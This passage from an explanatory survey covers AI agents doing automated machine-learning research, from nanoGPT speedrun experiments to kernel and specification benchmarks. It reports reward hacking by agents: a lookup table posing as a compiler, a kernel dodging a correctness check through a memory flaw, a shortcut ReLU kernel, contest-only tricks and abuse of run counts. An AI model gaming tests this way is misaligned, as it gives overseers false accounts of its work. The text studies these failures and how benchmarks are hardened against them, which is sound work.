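*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also tried three remedies for independent attempts, with 12 hours for each. Without a remedy, the selected entry reached the 62.6th percentile and the gap was 5.4 points. Strict instructions on how to validate reduced the gap to 3.8 points and raised the selected entry to the 63.7th percentile. A fixed validation set with hidden answers reduced the gap to 4.5 points, but the selected entry fell to the 61.6th percentile, perhaps because the agent had less training data.

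Giving every attempt the same simple starting solution and validation set produced the smallest gap, 2.0 points, but mainly because the best entries got worse. The selected entry scored only 61.2. The confidence intervals for all four versions overlap, so none of the remedies has a proven benefit.

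## Training a small language model faster: the nanoGPT speedrun

Research agents in Kaggle competitions did best when a separate program scored their work. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan, gives every entrant a scoring program. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed quality in as little time, or as few training steps, as possible. People have been breaking its records since 2024, so agents' results can be compared with human ones.

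### The task and its human records

The model has 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and trains on FineWeb, a collection of web text. It has to reach a validation loss of 3.28. This loss is the average of −ln p over held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Since e^(−3.28) is about 0.038, a model at the target typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 27.

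One track of the contest measures time on eight H100 graphics processors and allows almost any change to the training code. The optimizer track counts steps, which are updates of the model's weights. Entrants there may change only the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and related settings such as the learning rate and initial weights. *Leaderboard*, a results file written for AI agents on this track, gives baselines of 5,625 steps for the common optimizer AdamW and 3,500 for Muon, which originated in the speedrun.

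Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the timed track, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that four of these records credited an agent alongside a person (METR, 2026). One of these agents noticed that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but recent human records were often no deeper.

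### Eighteen models without the internet

In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published the largest experiment so far in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs on the optimizer track by agents using 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 processors, a training script, a rulebook and an instruction to keep lowering the number of steps, but no internet access. The script needed 3,290 steps at the start, and the best human entry, which was still awaiting review, needed 2,600. The agents knew a better method existed, but not what it was.

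Prime Intellect reports progress as a share of the gap between these two numbers:

share closed = (3,290 − record) / (3,290 − 2,600).

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 564 of the 690 steps in the gap, or 82%. The table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Record after 24 hours | Best record | Length of run (days) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
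| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, its maker's harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 27% |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 3,150 | 1.8 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5's progress slowed sharply after the first day, when it saved 280 steps. It saved another 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. The final ranking partly reflects how long each run lasted, since Fable 5 ran for eight times as long as GPT-5.5. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens, so extra time does not explain their lead.

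Chance has a large effect on any single run. Two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the average distance and the results are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 48 steps (54/1.13). Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 on the first day is therefore weak evidence that it is the better researcher, and the 44-step gap between Kimi K3's two harnesses could easily be chance. Fable 5's 224-step lead over GPT-5.5 is far too large to be luck.

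For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and extended only the most promising one. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical run, which is about 41 steps here. A typical Fable 5 run would therefore have been closer to 3,050 steps than 3,010 after a day, and models with more than three runs had a larger advantage. This selection doesn't affect the count of steps saved after the first day, because those savings came after the choice. But they come from only one run per model, and another Fable 5 run might have stalled at 2,900 steps.

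The experiment shows that some models use the loop much better than others. It did not measure how much of the gain came from feedback, because it did not compare the loop with independent tries.

### How much luck the record rule allows

The loss varies between runs of the same recipe, mainly because each seed gives the model different starting weights. To claim a record, an agent has to train the model with its recipe eight times, using seeds it cannot change. A locked program accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose this threshold so that a recipe would pass by luck alone about one time in a thousand.

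Those numbers imply a certain amount of noise. Take a recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28, so that it just fails to beat the target. To pass, the average of eight runs has to come out 0.00141 too low. A normal variable falls that far below its mean one time in a thousand if the distance is 3.09 standard errors. With σ as the standard deviation of a single run,

0.00141 = 3.09 · σ/√8, so σ ≈ 0.0013.

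djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, measured this noise directly on the timed track. Ten runs of the record code of the time had a standard deviation of 0.00145, close to the implied value. If the optimizer track is equally noisy, the chance of a false pass is about three in a thousand.

An agent that works for days can make many claims. The chance of at least one false record in 100 claims, all by recipes that sit exactly at 3.28, is

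1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%,

or 26% with the noise that djdumpling measured. This is the worst case. A recipe with a true loss of 3.281 would need to be lucky by more than five standard errors, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million.

A false record would also be small. When djdumpling's team cut the record code from 1,440 steps to 1,410, the loss rose by 0.00375, or about 0.0018 for each 1% of the steps. If the same rate holds on the optimizer track, the margin of 0.00141 equals about 25 steps. Luck in the final test would therefore explain almost none of the 564 steps Fable 5 saved. It matters more at the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-5.5 had saved only 56 steps and several models were within ten steps of one another.

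Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs at eight because agents in earlier experiments had abused their freedom to choose it. An agent that adds runs one at a time and stops as soon as the average falls below the threshold gets another chance to pass by luck with each run. Rules can also contain errors. *Leaderboard* sensibly tells agents that a single run must score below 3.275, but its formula for several runs has the inequality reversed, so an agent that followed it literally could report an average loss of 3.30 as a record.

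### What the same eight seeds leave untested

Every claim is tested on the same eight seeds, so a recipe can pass partly because it suits them. A second test on these seeds would not reveal this, because the loss changes much less when an agent reruns a recipe on the same seed than it does between seeds. The slight change between reruns occurs because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

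The problem grows if an agent also uses some of these seeds to choose among recipes. Suppose it tries 20 equally good variants on three of the eight seeds and submits the one with the lowest average. That average will typically be about 1.87 standard errors below the true mean, or 1.87 × 0.0013/√3 ≈ 0.0014. Because these three runs make up three eighths of the final average, they lower it by about 0.0005, more than a third of the margin meant to guard against luck. By the conversion above, this equals only about nine steps, and testing the recipe on eight new seeds would remove it.

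All the losses also come from one sample of validation text, and agents may test recipes against it hundreds of times. Serious overfitting to the sample is unlikely, because the model never trains on it and the agent can only choose among recipes. Choosing one recipe out of a thousand conveys at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) of information about the sample, far too little to describe its contents.

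A bigger gap is that the record rule doesn't test whether a recipe also helps with a larger model, a different kind of text or a lower target loss. Prime Intellect itself is not convinced that methods from this kind of contest would be useful for training real models. Some speedrun ideas have transferred, however. For example, developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have adopted Muon.

### How strong runs differed from weak ones

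Almost all the models came up with the same useful ideas, so they differed mostly in how they tested them. Weaker models often dropped a whole family of methods after one run on one seed, but noise can make a useful method look bad in a single run. Suppose a change truly lowers the loss by 0.001, which is worth roughly 18 steps. The estimated standard deviation of a single run's loss is 0.0013, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0013, or about 0.0018, and the better recipe will look worse 29% of the time. With three runs of each recipe this falls to 17%, and with eight to 6%.

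Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when their own estimate of the noise justified it. The rulebook's noise figure was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and most of the top results came from these runs. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the noise is much smaller when two recipes are compared on the same seed. If sharing a seed cuts the noise to a third, an agent needs only a ninth as many training runs to detect the same difference. This may be the most useful thing any of the agents learned, though it also makes their choices depend more on particular seeds.

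Weaker models also mistook their own programming errors for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful normalisation method because of bugs in its own scaling code. Kimi K3 handled a similar failure better. It tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. It then reproduced the fault on a tiny artificial problem and found that the updates pointed almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the loss. Kimi K3 rejected SOAP only after the repaired version reached 3.57, which was still much worse than Muon.

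The best runs kept going back to earlier decisions and found gains that a greedy loop would have missed. After adding a component, the agents removed the others one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new one made them useless. Opus 5 got another record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helped together. It also saved 31 steps by retesting an old idea late in its run.

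Theory was sometimes a poor guide. Muon takes the matrix of proposed weight changes and pushes its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, towards 1. It does this by applying the map

x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

several times to each singular value. Kimi K3 searched for better values of a, b and c. The usual ones left the results spread between 0.68 and 1.13, while its own brought them all to between 0.999 and 1.001. In training, however, the loss was 0.0021 higher with the new values. A single pair of runs on different seeds could easily differ by that much, so this was at most moderate evidence against them, but it gave no sign that the cleaner mathematics helped.

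### Old ideas in new combinations

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes combined better-tuned optimizers, limits on the size of weights and updates, longer periods at a high learning rate, and weight averaging near the end of training. All of these resemble published techniques, which a model can reproduce from its training data without internet access. The models also have different training cutoffs, so some of the newer models' lead may come from training on more recent papers.

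An earlier experiment shows how much agents can gain from other people's ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked on the optimizer track for about two weeks in spring 2026 and could read the code that human entrants had posted. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990. In August, without the internet, GPT-5.5 got no further than 3,234. Access to human code may not explain the whole gap, because the August run lasted only 1.1 days and the spring agents had far more computing power, about 14,000 processor hours between them.

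The history of the spring runs supports the same conclusion. The best recipe used Contra-Muon, a method published by a human entrant. Claude found it only because the researchers had to restart the agent, which then looked at the public code again. During the experiment, the human record overtook both agents. The agents regained the lead after building on the new human entries. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or stop an agent from fixating on one method.

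To force originality, the researchers also ran a phase in which every idea had to pass a check that it was neither a known method nor a mere change of settings. Neither agent improved on the baseline, but the small number of runs weakens this as evidence of a limit on what the agents can do. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's archive, lists 10,428 runs in total, with only 335 in this phase and 2,770 in the one before it.

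People rely heavily on existing ideas too. METR sorted the 77 human and AI records on the timed track by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of known ideas a further 3.0 times, and new inventions another 1.6 times. But the share of inventions grew as ideas that were easy to borrow ran out, reaching a third of the records since January 2025. An agent that can only recombine known methods would therefore probably fall behind people in the later stages.

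### Agents that chased noise

Prime Intellect's agents had to pass a statistical test before they could claim a record, but the curve from a separate experiment by METR (2026) includes every apparent improvement. Six models started from the timed track's March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing over five days. The agents could score a solution as often as they liked, and the instructions recommended running promising ones eight times.

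All six record curves showed progress. METR then did at least 40 reruns of each solution with a reported improvement. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared entirely, so they had come from lucky measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

Some of the remaining gains were useful only under the contest's rules. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target, which saves time only because the contest stops at exactly that loss. The contest's maintainer would have rejected this change and a similar one by Opus 4.8 as brittle. The maintainer judged that changes worth accepting made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The best of them was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying step times in its logs. But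 most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants only adjusted settings.

METR also compared the agents' cost with that of human work. After interviewing two leading contributors, it estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours and costs about $2,500. For each agent, it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which the agent achieves at least as much as a person would for the same money. This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000, they fall to $120 and $160, respectively, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

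The starting point also matters because a model may remember later records. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had added later. METR did not use those runs as evidence. In the main experiment, none of the models showed knowledge of records after the starting point, so they probably found the small gains themselves.

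*NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, also found limited progress. Its agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 processors without internet access, and they recovered only 9.3% of the improvement people had made in five months. They used most of their computing power to adjust settings and rarely tried a new algorithm, even when they had reasoned about one. The 9.3% is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 82% because the two figures measure different gaps, and the older GPT-5.5 closed only 8% in Prime Intellect's experiment.

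### Autoresearch and Recursive's three records

Karpathy's experiment from the first section used a program called autoresearch, which he has released publicly. It reverses the speedrun by fixing the training time and measuring the model's quality. Each attempt trains a small model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and the score is the validation loss in bits per byte of text. Measuring loss per byte rather than per token keeps an agent from improving its score just by cutting the text into shorter tokens, since the number of bytes stays the same.

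bhavsarpratik, in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, argues that the equal time limit and this measure make the decision to keep an edit trustworthy. They do make attempts comparable, but they do not remove luck, which alone would set about seven records in 700 equally good attempts. The transfer of Karpathy's 20 changes to a larger model is better evidence that many of them were real.

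Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents then worked on the same task in a shared project, autoresearch@home. The company Recursive used the project's best result as a comparison for its own automated research system, which runs many lines of experiments in parallel and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports records on this task and two others:

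| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, loss after five minutes (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Timed nanoGPT speedrun (lower is better) | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed of 235 graphics processor programs, relative to an estimated limit of 1 (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

In the autoresearch comparison, the community's best solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as the Recursive system's solution to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. Recursive removed minor reward hacks from the community's solution before testing it and averaged its score over ten seeds. The system also checked its own results for reward hacks and chance variation before counting them as progress.

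The autoresearch task starts from code that experts had already tuned, so Recursive also ran its system from a plain, untuned model. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the community's best. The system can therefore assemble a strong training recipe almost from scratch, but Recursive points out that it may not have rediscovered the methods independently, because the underlying models may have already learned them in training.

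### Why the size of a speedup depends on the start

Gains on these tasks range from about 1% to nearly 50%, largely because the agents started from, or competed with, code of very different quality. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) gave an evolutionary search the ordinary nanoGPT training code, which had not been optimized in the speedrun. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

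| Experiment | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* | Ordinary nanoGPT code | 45% of time |
| Prime Intellect, Fable 5 | A tuned Muon baseline | 17% of steps |
| Recursive | The latest speedrun record | 2.8% of time |
| METR, Opus 4.8 | The record of March 2026 | About 1.5% of time |

The smallest savings in the table may be as impressive as the larger ones. By 2026, human entrants on the timed track were also competing over fractions of a second. djdumpling and two classmates tried about two dozen ideas, most of which made things worse, before one idea cut 0.6 seconds from the record of 81.8 seconds.

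The same caution applies to the largest reported speedup. According to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude can make training code about 52 times faster. The figure probably comes from an internal test in which, as Prime Intellect describes it, the agent speeds up code that trains a model on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. This is more than the 31-fold gain that people achieved on the timed speedrun in almost two years, but it does not make Claude the better researcher. Code that nobody has tuned can contain many large inefficiencies with known fixes, and an agent that removes them all may still speed up code that experts have worked on for years by only 1 or 2%.

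## Code improved against visible tests

The nanoGPT speedrun times a complete training run, so a faster component helps only if the whole run gets faster. Many loops that improve code use a narrower score, such as the speed of one component or the results of a list of short tests, because it is quick enough to compute after every edit. Two studies by the same team let agents improve code against visible tests of this kind, then scored the results on hidden tests closer to real use.

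### Fast kernels and delivery routes

A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Fast kernels save a lot of computing time, but few people can write them. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 250 tasks. Each task is to speed up working code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, without changing its output. The code is a single operation in 100 tasks, a short sequence of operations in another 100, and a complete network in 50. The scoring program compares the outputs of the original and new versions on five random inputs, then times both.

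The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks on the first try. After several revisions based on error messages and timing data, the share of tasks on which a model beat PyTorch rose from 12% to 43% for single operations and from 36% to 72% for sequences of operations. Allowing 100 independent tries per task raised one model's share on sequences from 4% to 37%.

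*ALE-Bench* takes its 40 problems from programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. The problems have no known best solution, so scores can keep rising. In one problem described by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), a program has two seconds to choose a set number of deliveries from a long list and plan a short route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off point. Contestants have between four hours and two weeks to refine their programs, and can test them on as many generated examples as they like. In the longer contests, a separate, larger set of hidden cases decides the ranking.

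### Visible gains without hidden gains

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), of the company Weco AI, used both benchmarks in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper later reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*. Their agent ran 100-step tree searches on 43 kernel tasks and 10 contest problems, with three runs per task for each of three models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. For kernel tasks, the visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the training speed of a network that used it. For contest problems, the visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

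In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. Zhao and colleagues count all these runs as reward hacking.

A kernel that runs fast on its own can still be useless in training. Training has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. A kernel that handles only the forward pass can stop the network from learning. Some kernels work only for the input sizes in the test. Others gain speed by lowering the numerical precision of the whole program, which can cause errors in other calculations.

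Even a sound kernel may make little difference to a training run. If a kernel takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the speed of the whole run is multiplied by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 2% of a training run's time makes the run only about 1% faster. If measured training speeds vary with a standard deviation of 2%, this real gain would look like no gain about 31% of the time, and the study would record it as reward hacking.

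The study's rule has other weaknesses. It counts a run as reward hacking if the kernel crashes in the training test, whether the agent exploited the scorer or made an ordinary mistake. It also counts any visible speedup above 1.0, however small, so an agent whose kernels only matched PyTorch's speed would soon pass the threshold by luck.

Luck cannot explain the whole difference, because the visible gain exceeded the hidden gain by an average of 70 to 96% of the baseline's performance, depending on the model. But a difference this large can arise without an exploit. The kernel in the example above gains 100% on its own and 1% in training, a difference of 99 points. The 73.8% is therefore good evidence that the speed of an isolated kernel poorly predicts training speed, but much weaker evidence that agents were exploiting the test.

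The 46.8% on ALE-Bench mostly reflects test reuse or luck rather than reward hacking as defined earlier. The agents wrote programs that suited the visible cases but did no better on the full set.

### Why the share grows with more steps

On KernelBench, the reported share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the legitimate gains come from early steps, while later steps increasingly select exploits.

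The share of reward hacking could also rise without exploits becoming more common among visible gains. A run counts as reward hacking only once it has a visible gain, and the number of tasks with one can only grow, because a task's best score never falls. Suppose two thirds of visible gains fail the hidden test at every step. If 40% of tasks have a visible gain after 10 steps and 87% after 100, the share of reward hacking rises from about 27% to 58%, almost exactly as reported. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to divide the number of failures by the number of visible gains at each step.

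More self-improvement does not always bring more hacking either. In AIDE², the research agent that rewrites its own code, the hacking rate fell.

### Asking the agent to criticise its gains

Zhao and colleagues also had the model review its own search. The model used the history of edits and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning. In three versions, the review ran with a fixed probability after each step, and in a fourth it ran after each new record score. The table shows the share of runs that counted as reward hacking.

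| Reviews | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new record | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help on KernelBench when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Yet each figure should come from 387 runs (43 tasks, three models and three repeats), so a drop of 17 points is about five times its standard error if the runs are independent. Some other difference between the batches of runs may have contributed.

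Reviews after each record had opposite effects on the two benchmarks. The increase on ALE-Bench, about 21 points, is less certain because it comes from only 90 runs per version. One reason to expect little from reviews is that the search still favours the highest visible score, so an exploit can remain the record even after the model has criticised it.

### SpecBench: features that must work together

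In kernel tasks, agents improve small pieces of code. In the 30 tasks of *SpecBench*, they build whole systems from a written specification. The systems range from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel, and the reference solutions have between 1,500 and 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification says that the features have to work together, and the reference solution passes every test.

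Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source program OpenCode with several other models. In about 2,000 runs, nearly all combinations of agent and search pattern came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores, and models with less general knowledge tended to have larger gaps.

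The gap was also larger for larger programs. According to the abstract, it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. In the main text, the figure is 27 points and refers to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. At that rate, the gap in the worst runs would be about 50 points wider on the largest task than on the smallest. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

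Part of the trend may arise because large tasks have about as many visible tests as small ones. Tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, and those with 25,000 or more have 54, which is one test for every 96 lines of the smaller reference solutions and one for every 844 lines of the larger ones. An agent can therefore pass all the visible tests of a large system while leaving much more of it unwritten. Agents also had little time for systems of this size. Each step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a tree search typically finished within two to four hours.

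### Unfinished programs also leave a gap

A positive gap does not always indicate reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues argue that it does because the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. Suppose an agent makes no attempt to exploit the tests and writes a program that handles each feature correctly 95% of the time. Each visible test checks one feature, while each hidden test needs three to work at once. If failures are independent and combining features causes no additional errors, the program scores 95% on the visible tests and 0.95³, or about 86%, on the hidden ones, a gap of 9 points.

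A gap of zero is no proof of quality either. Some of the C compilers that agents wrote for SpecBench had no gap because they failed both sets of tests. (A compiler translates a program into instructions the computer can run.) It is more informative to look at both scores, as in these four programs from the study:

| Program | Visible | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex, earlier version | 53% | 43% | 10 |
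| Lookup table that replaced it | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The second program is a clear case of reward hacking. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test and returned the stored answer. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search selected the table because it scored 44 points higher on the visible tests. As a result, the hidden score fell from 43% to zero.

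The database, by contrast, was a partial success with a very misleading score. Its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table, because the agent had written each feature separately. Despite this serious design fault, the program passed 35% of the hidden tests, whereas the empty starting code could do almost nothing. Its true quality therefore rose along with its score on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues write that this kind of unintentional failure is the most common and that deliberate exploits are rare.

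Claude's C Compiler is a useful comparison because it was never optimized for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, using an established suite of valid C programs as its test. The compiler correctly translates over 97% of SpecBench's valid hidden programs. Most of its gap comes from 61 tests that require a compiler to reject a faulty program, which its own test suite did not check. The gap score can therefore reflect fraud, a poorly designed database, or a good compiler whose tests were incomplete.

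SpecBench is more convincing as a measure of how much visible tests overstate quality than as a measure of reward hacking. Measuring reward hacking would require checking whether each change that raised the visible score also raised the hidden score, as the comparison of the two Codex compilers does.

### Search patterns, longer runs and better tests

The study compared three search patterns: AIDE's tree search, a single chain that returns its last version, and a single chain that keeps the best version so far. None was best for every agent. Tree search gave Codex its highest hidden scores but gave OpenCode its largest gap. The choice made almost no difference for Claude Code. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the search pattern, which fits the small differences between patterns in the first section's research tasks.

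Longer search did not close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. The typical gap grew in later steps with tree search and with the plain chain, and stayed flatter when the agent kept its best version. Among the worst runs, the gap often widened. The gap can grow even while the program improves. For example, if the visible score rises from 50% to 100% and the hidden score rises from 45% to 70%, the program is much better, but the gap has grown from 5 to 30 points.

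One remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. On the database task, this cut the gap from 35 to 9 points, though with only 11 hidden tests that is a difference of about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. More tests seem to help when an agent can build the missing parts but has had no signal that they are missing, and to help less when those parts are too hard for it.

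### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

An early and public case of a misleading score involved KernelBench. On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translated PyTorch code into a working kernel, then improved it through evolutionary search, for about $15 per kernel. The paper reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

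Within days, a Twitter user who tested the kernels found that some had avoided the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. The newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system "marked its own homework". Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the company's apology, which acknowledged that the system could find other exploits too. Sakana had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those scores, but it missed the memory exploit.

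The median didn't show how much a few false results can distort the average. If 98 kernels have a speedup of 1.5 and two have a false speedup of 80, the median stays at 1.5 but the average rises to 3.1. In the company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed.

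Some of the lost speedup did not come from cheating. The researchers excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them because a language model had judged the PyTorch code inefficient. In one of these tasks, the code multiplies by a matrix whose entries are all zero except on the diagonal, but treats it as a full matrix. A kernel that multiplies each row by one number instead was 51 times faster. The speedup is real, since the kernel computes the right answer, but it came only from removing waste in the original code.

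### How researchers have hardened kernel tests

The old speed scores had been unreliable, and the revised Sakana paper introduced its own benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels on several input configurations and includes the backward pass. The improved system still found speedups of up to 2.5 times in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Lange and colleagues found that giving the model summaries of its errors produced more working kernels than independent tries with the same amount of computing.

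The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which developed KernelBench, responded with *KernelBench v0.1*. The new version repairs tasks with nearly constant outputs, offers a wider range of random inputs, and makes many problems larger. One operation used to take 0.013 milliseconds, so starting the kernel could take longer than the calculation itself. The operation now takes about 7 milliseconds.

The lab also recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format used here, so the calculation needs at least

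137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds.

A kernel that appears to finish in less than the minimum time needed for the whole calculation cannot have done all of it. This check works without knowledge of the exploit, but it misses any cheat that doesn't bring the measured time below that minimum.

Other groups have used stricter checks in their own experiments. *The FM Agent* (2025) cuts the allowed numerical error to a hundredth of the earlier limit and times each kernel 128 times instead of 10. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screens both its own kernels and Sakana's published ones for gaming before comparing them, and replaces any rejected kernel with the next-fastest one.

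*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stricter tests change the results of recent models. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used no negative numbers, so the kernel could pass by returning its input unchanged, and it appeared to be 374 times faster. The new tests also multiply the inputs by −1, 3 and 0.01, which exposes such shortcuts.

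The researchers also made the baseline fairer by turning on a faster matrix multiplication mode that PyTorch users can enable with one line of code. With the fairer baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The fairer baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems and the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, so the weak baseline had distorted more of the results than shortcuts had.

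These models can still write faster code than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speedup on sequences of operations, in a number format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default. But Zhang and colleagues took the best of five independent tries and gave the models no feedback, so their study does not measure what a self-improvement loop would achieve.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for making benchmarks harder to exploit. One agent tries to pass a benchmark without solving the task, another repairs the scoring program, and a third step checks that legitimate solutions still pass. The success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on a set of tasks carried out in a computer terminal. On KernelBench, the third step used a single reference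 solution, so it missed a repair that blocked a legitimate way of loading kernels which that solution did not use.

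## Improving another model's training: gains after the first attempt and losses after the best

The coding agents in the last section could test most edits within minutes. When an agent trains another language model, each attempt involves preparing data, training the model and testing it, which can take hours. A run therefore contains only a few attempts, which makes progress harder to tell from luck.

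RSIBench-Data, a benchmark from July 2026, measures how well agents choose training data. Every agent works on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. In each round, the agent studies the model's failures, prepares a dataset and sets a few training options. A fixed service trains the model on the data, tests it and returns a score. The agent then revises its dataset and tries again, for up to 16 hours and $500 in training costs. At the end, the checkpoint (saved version of the model) with the best score gets a second, official evaluation.

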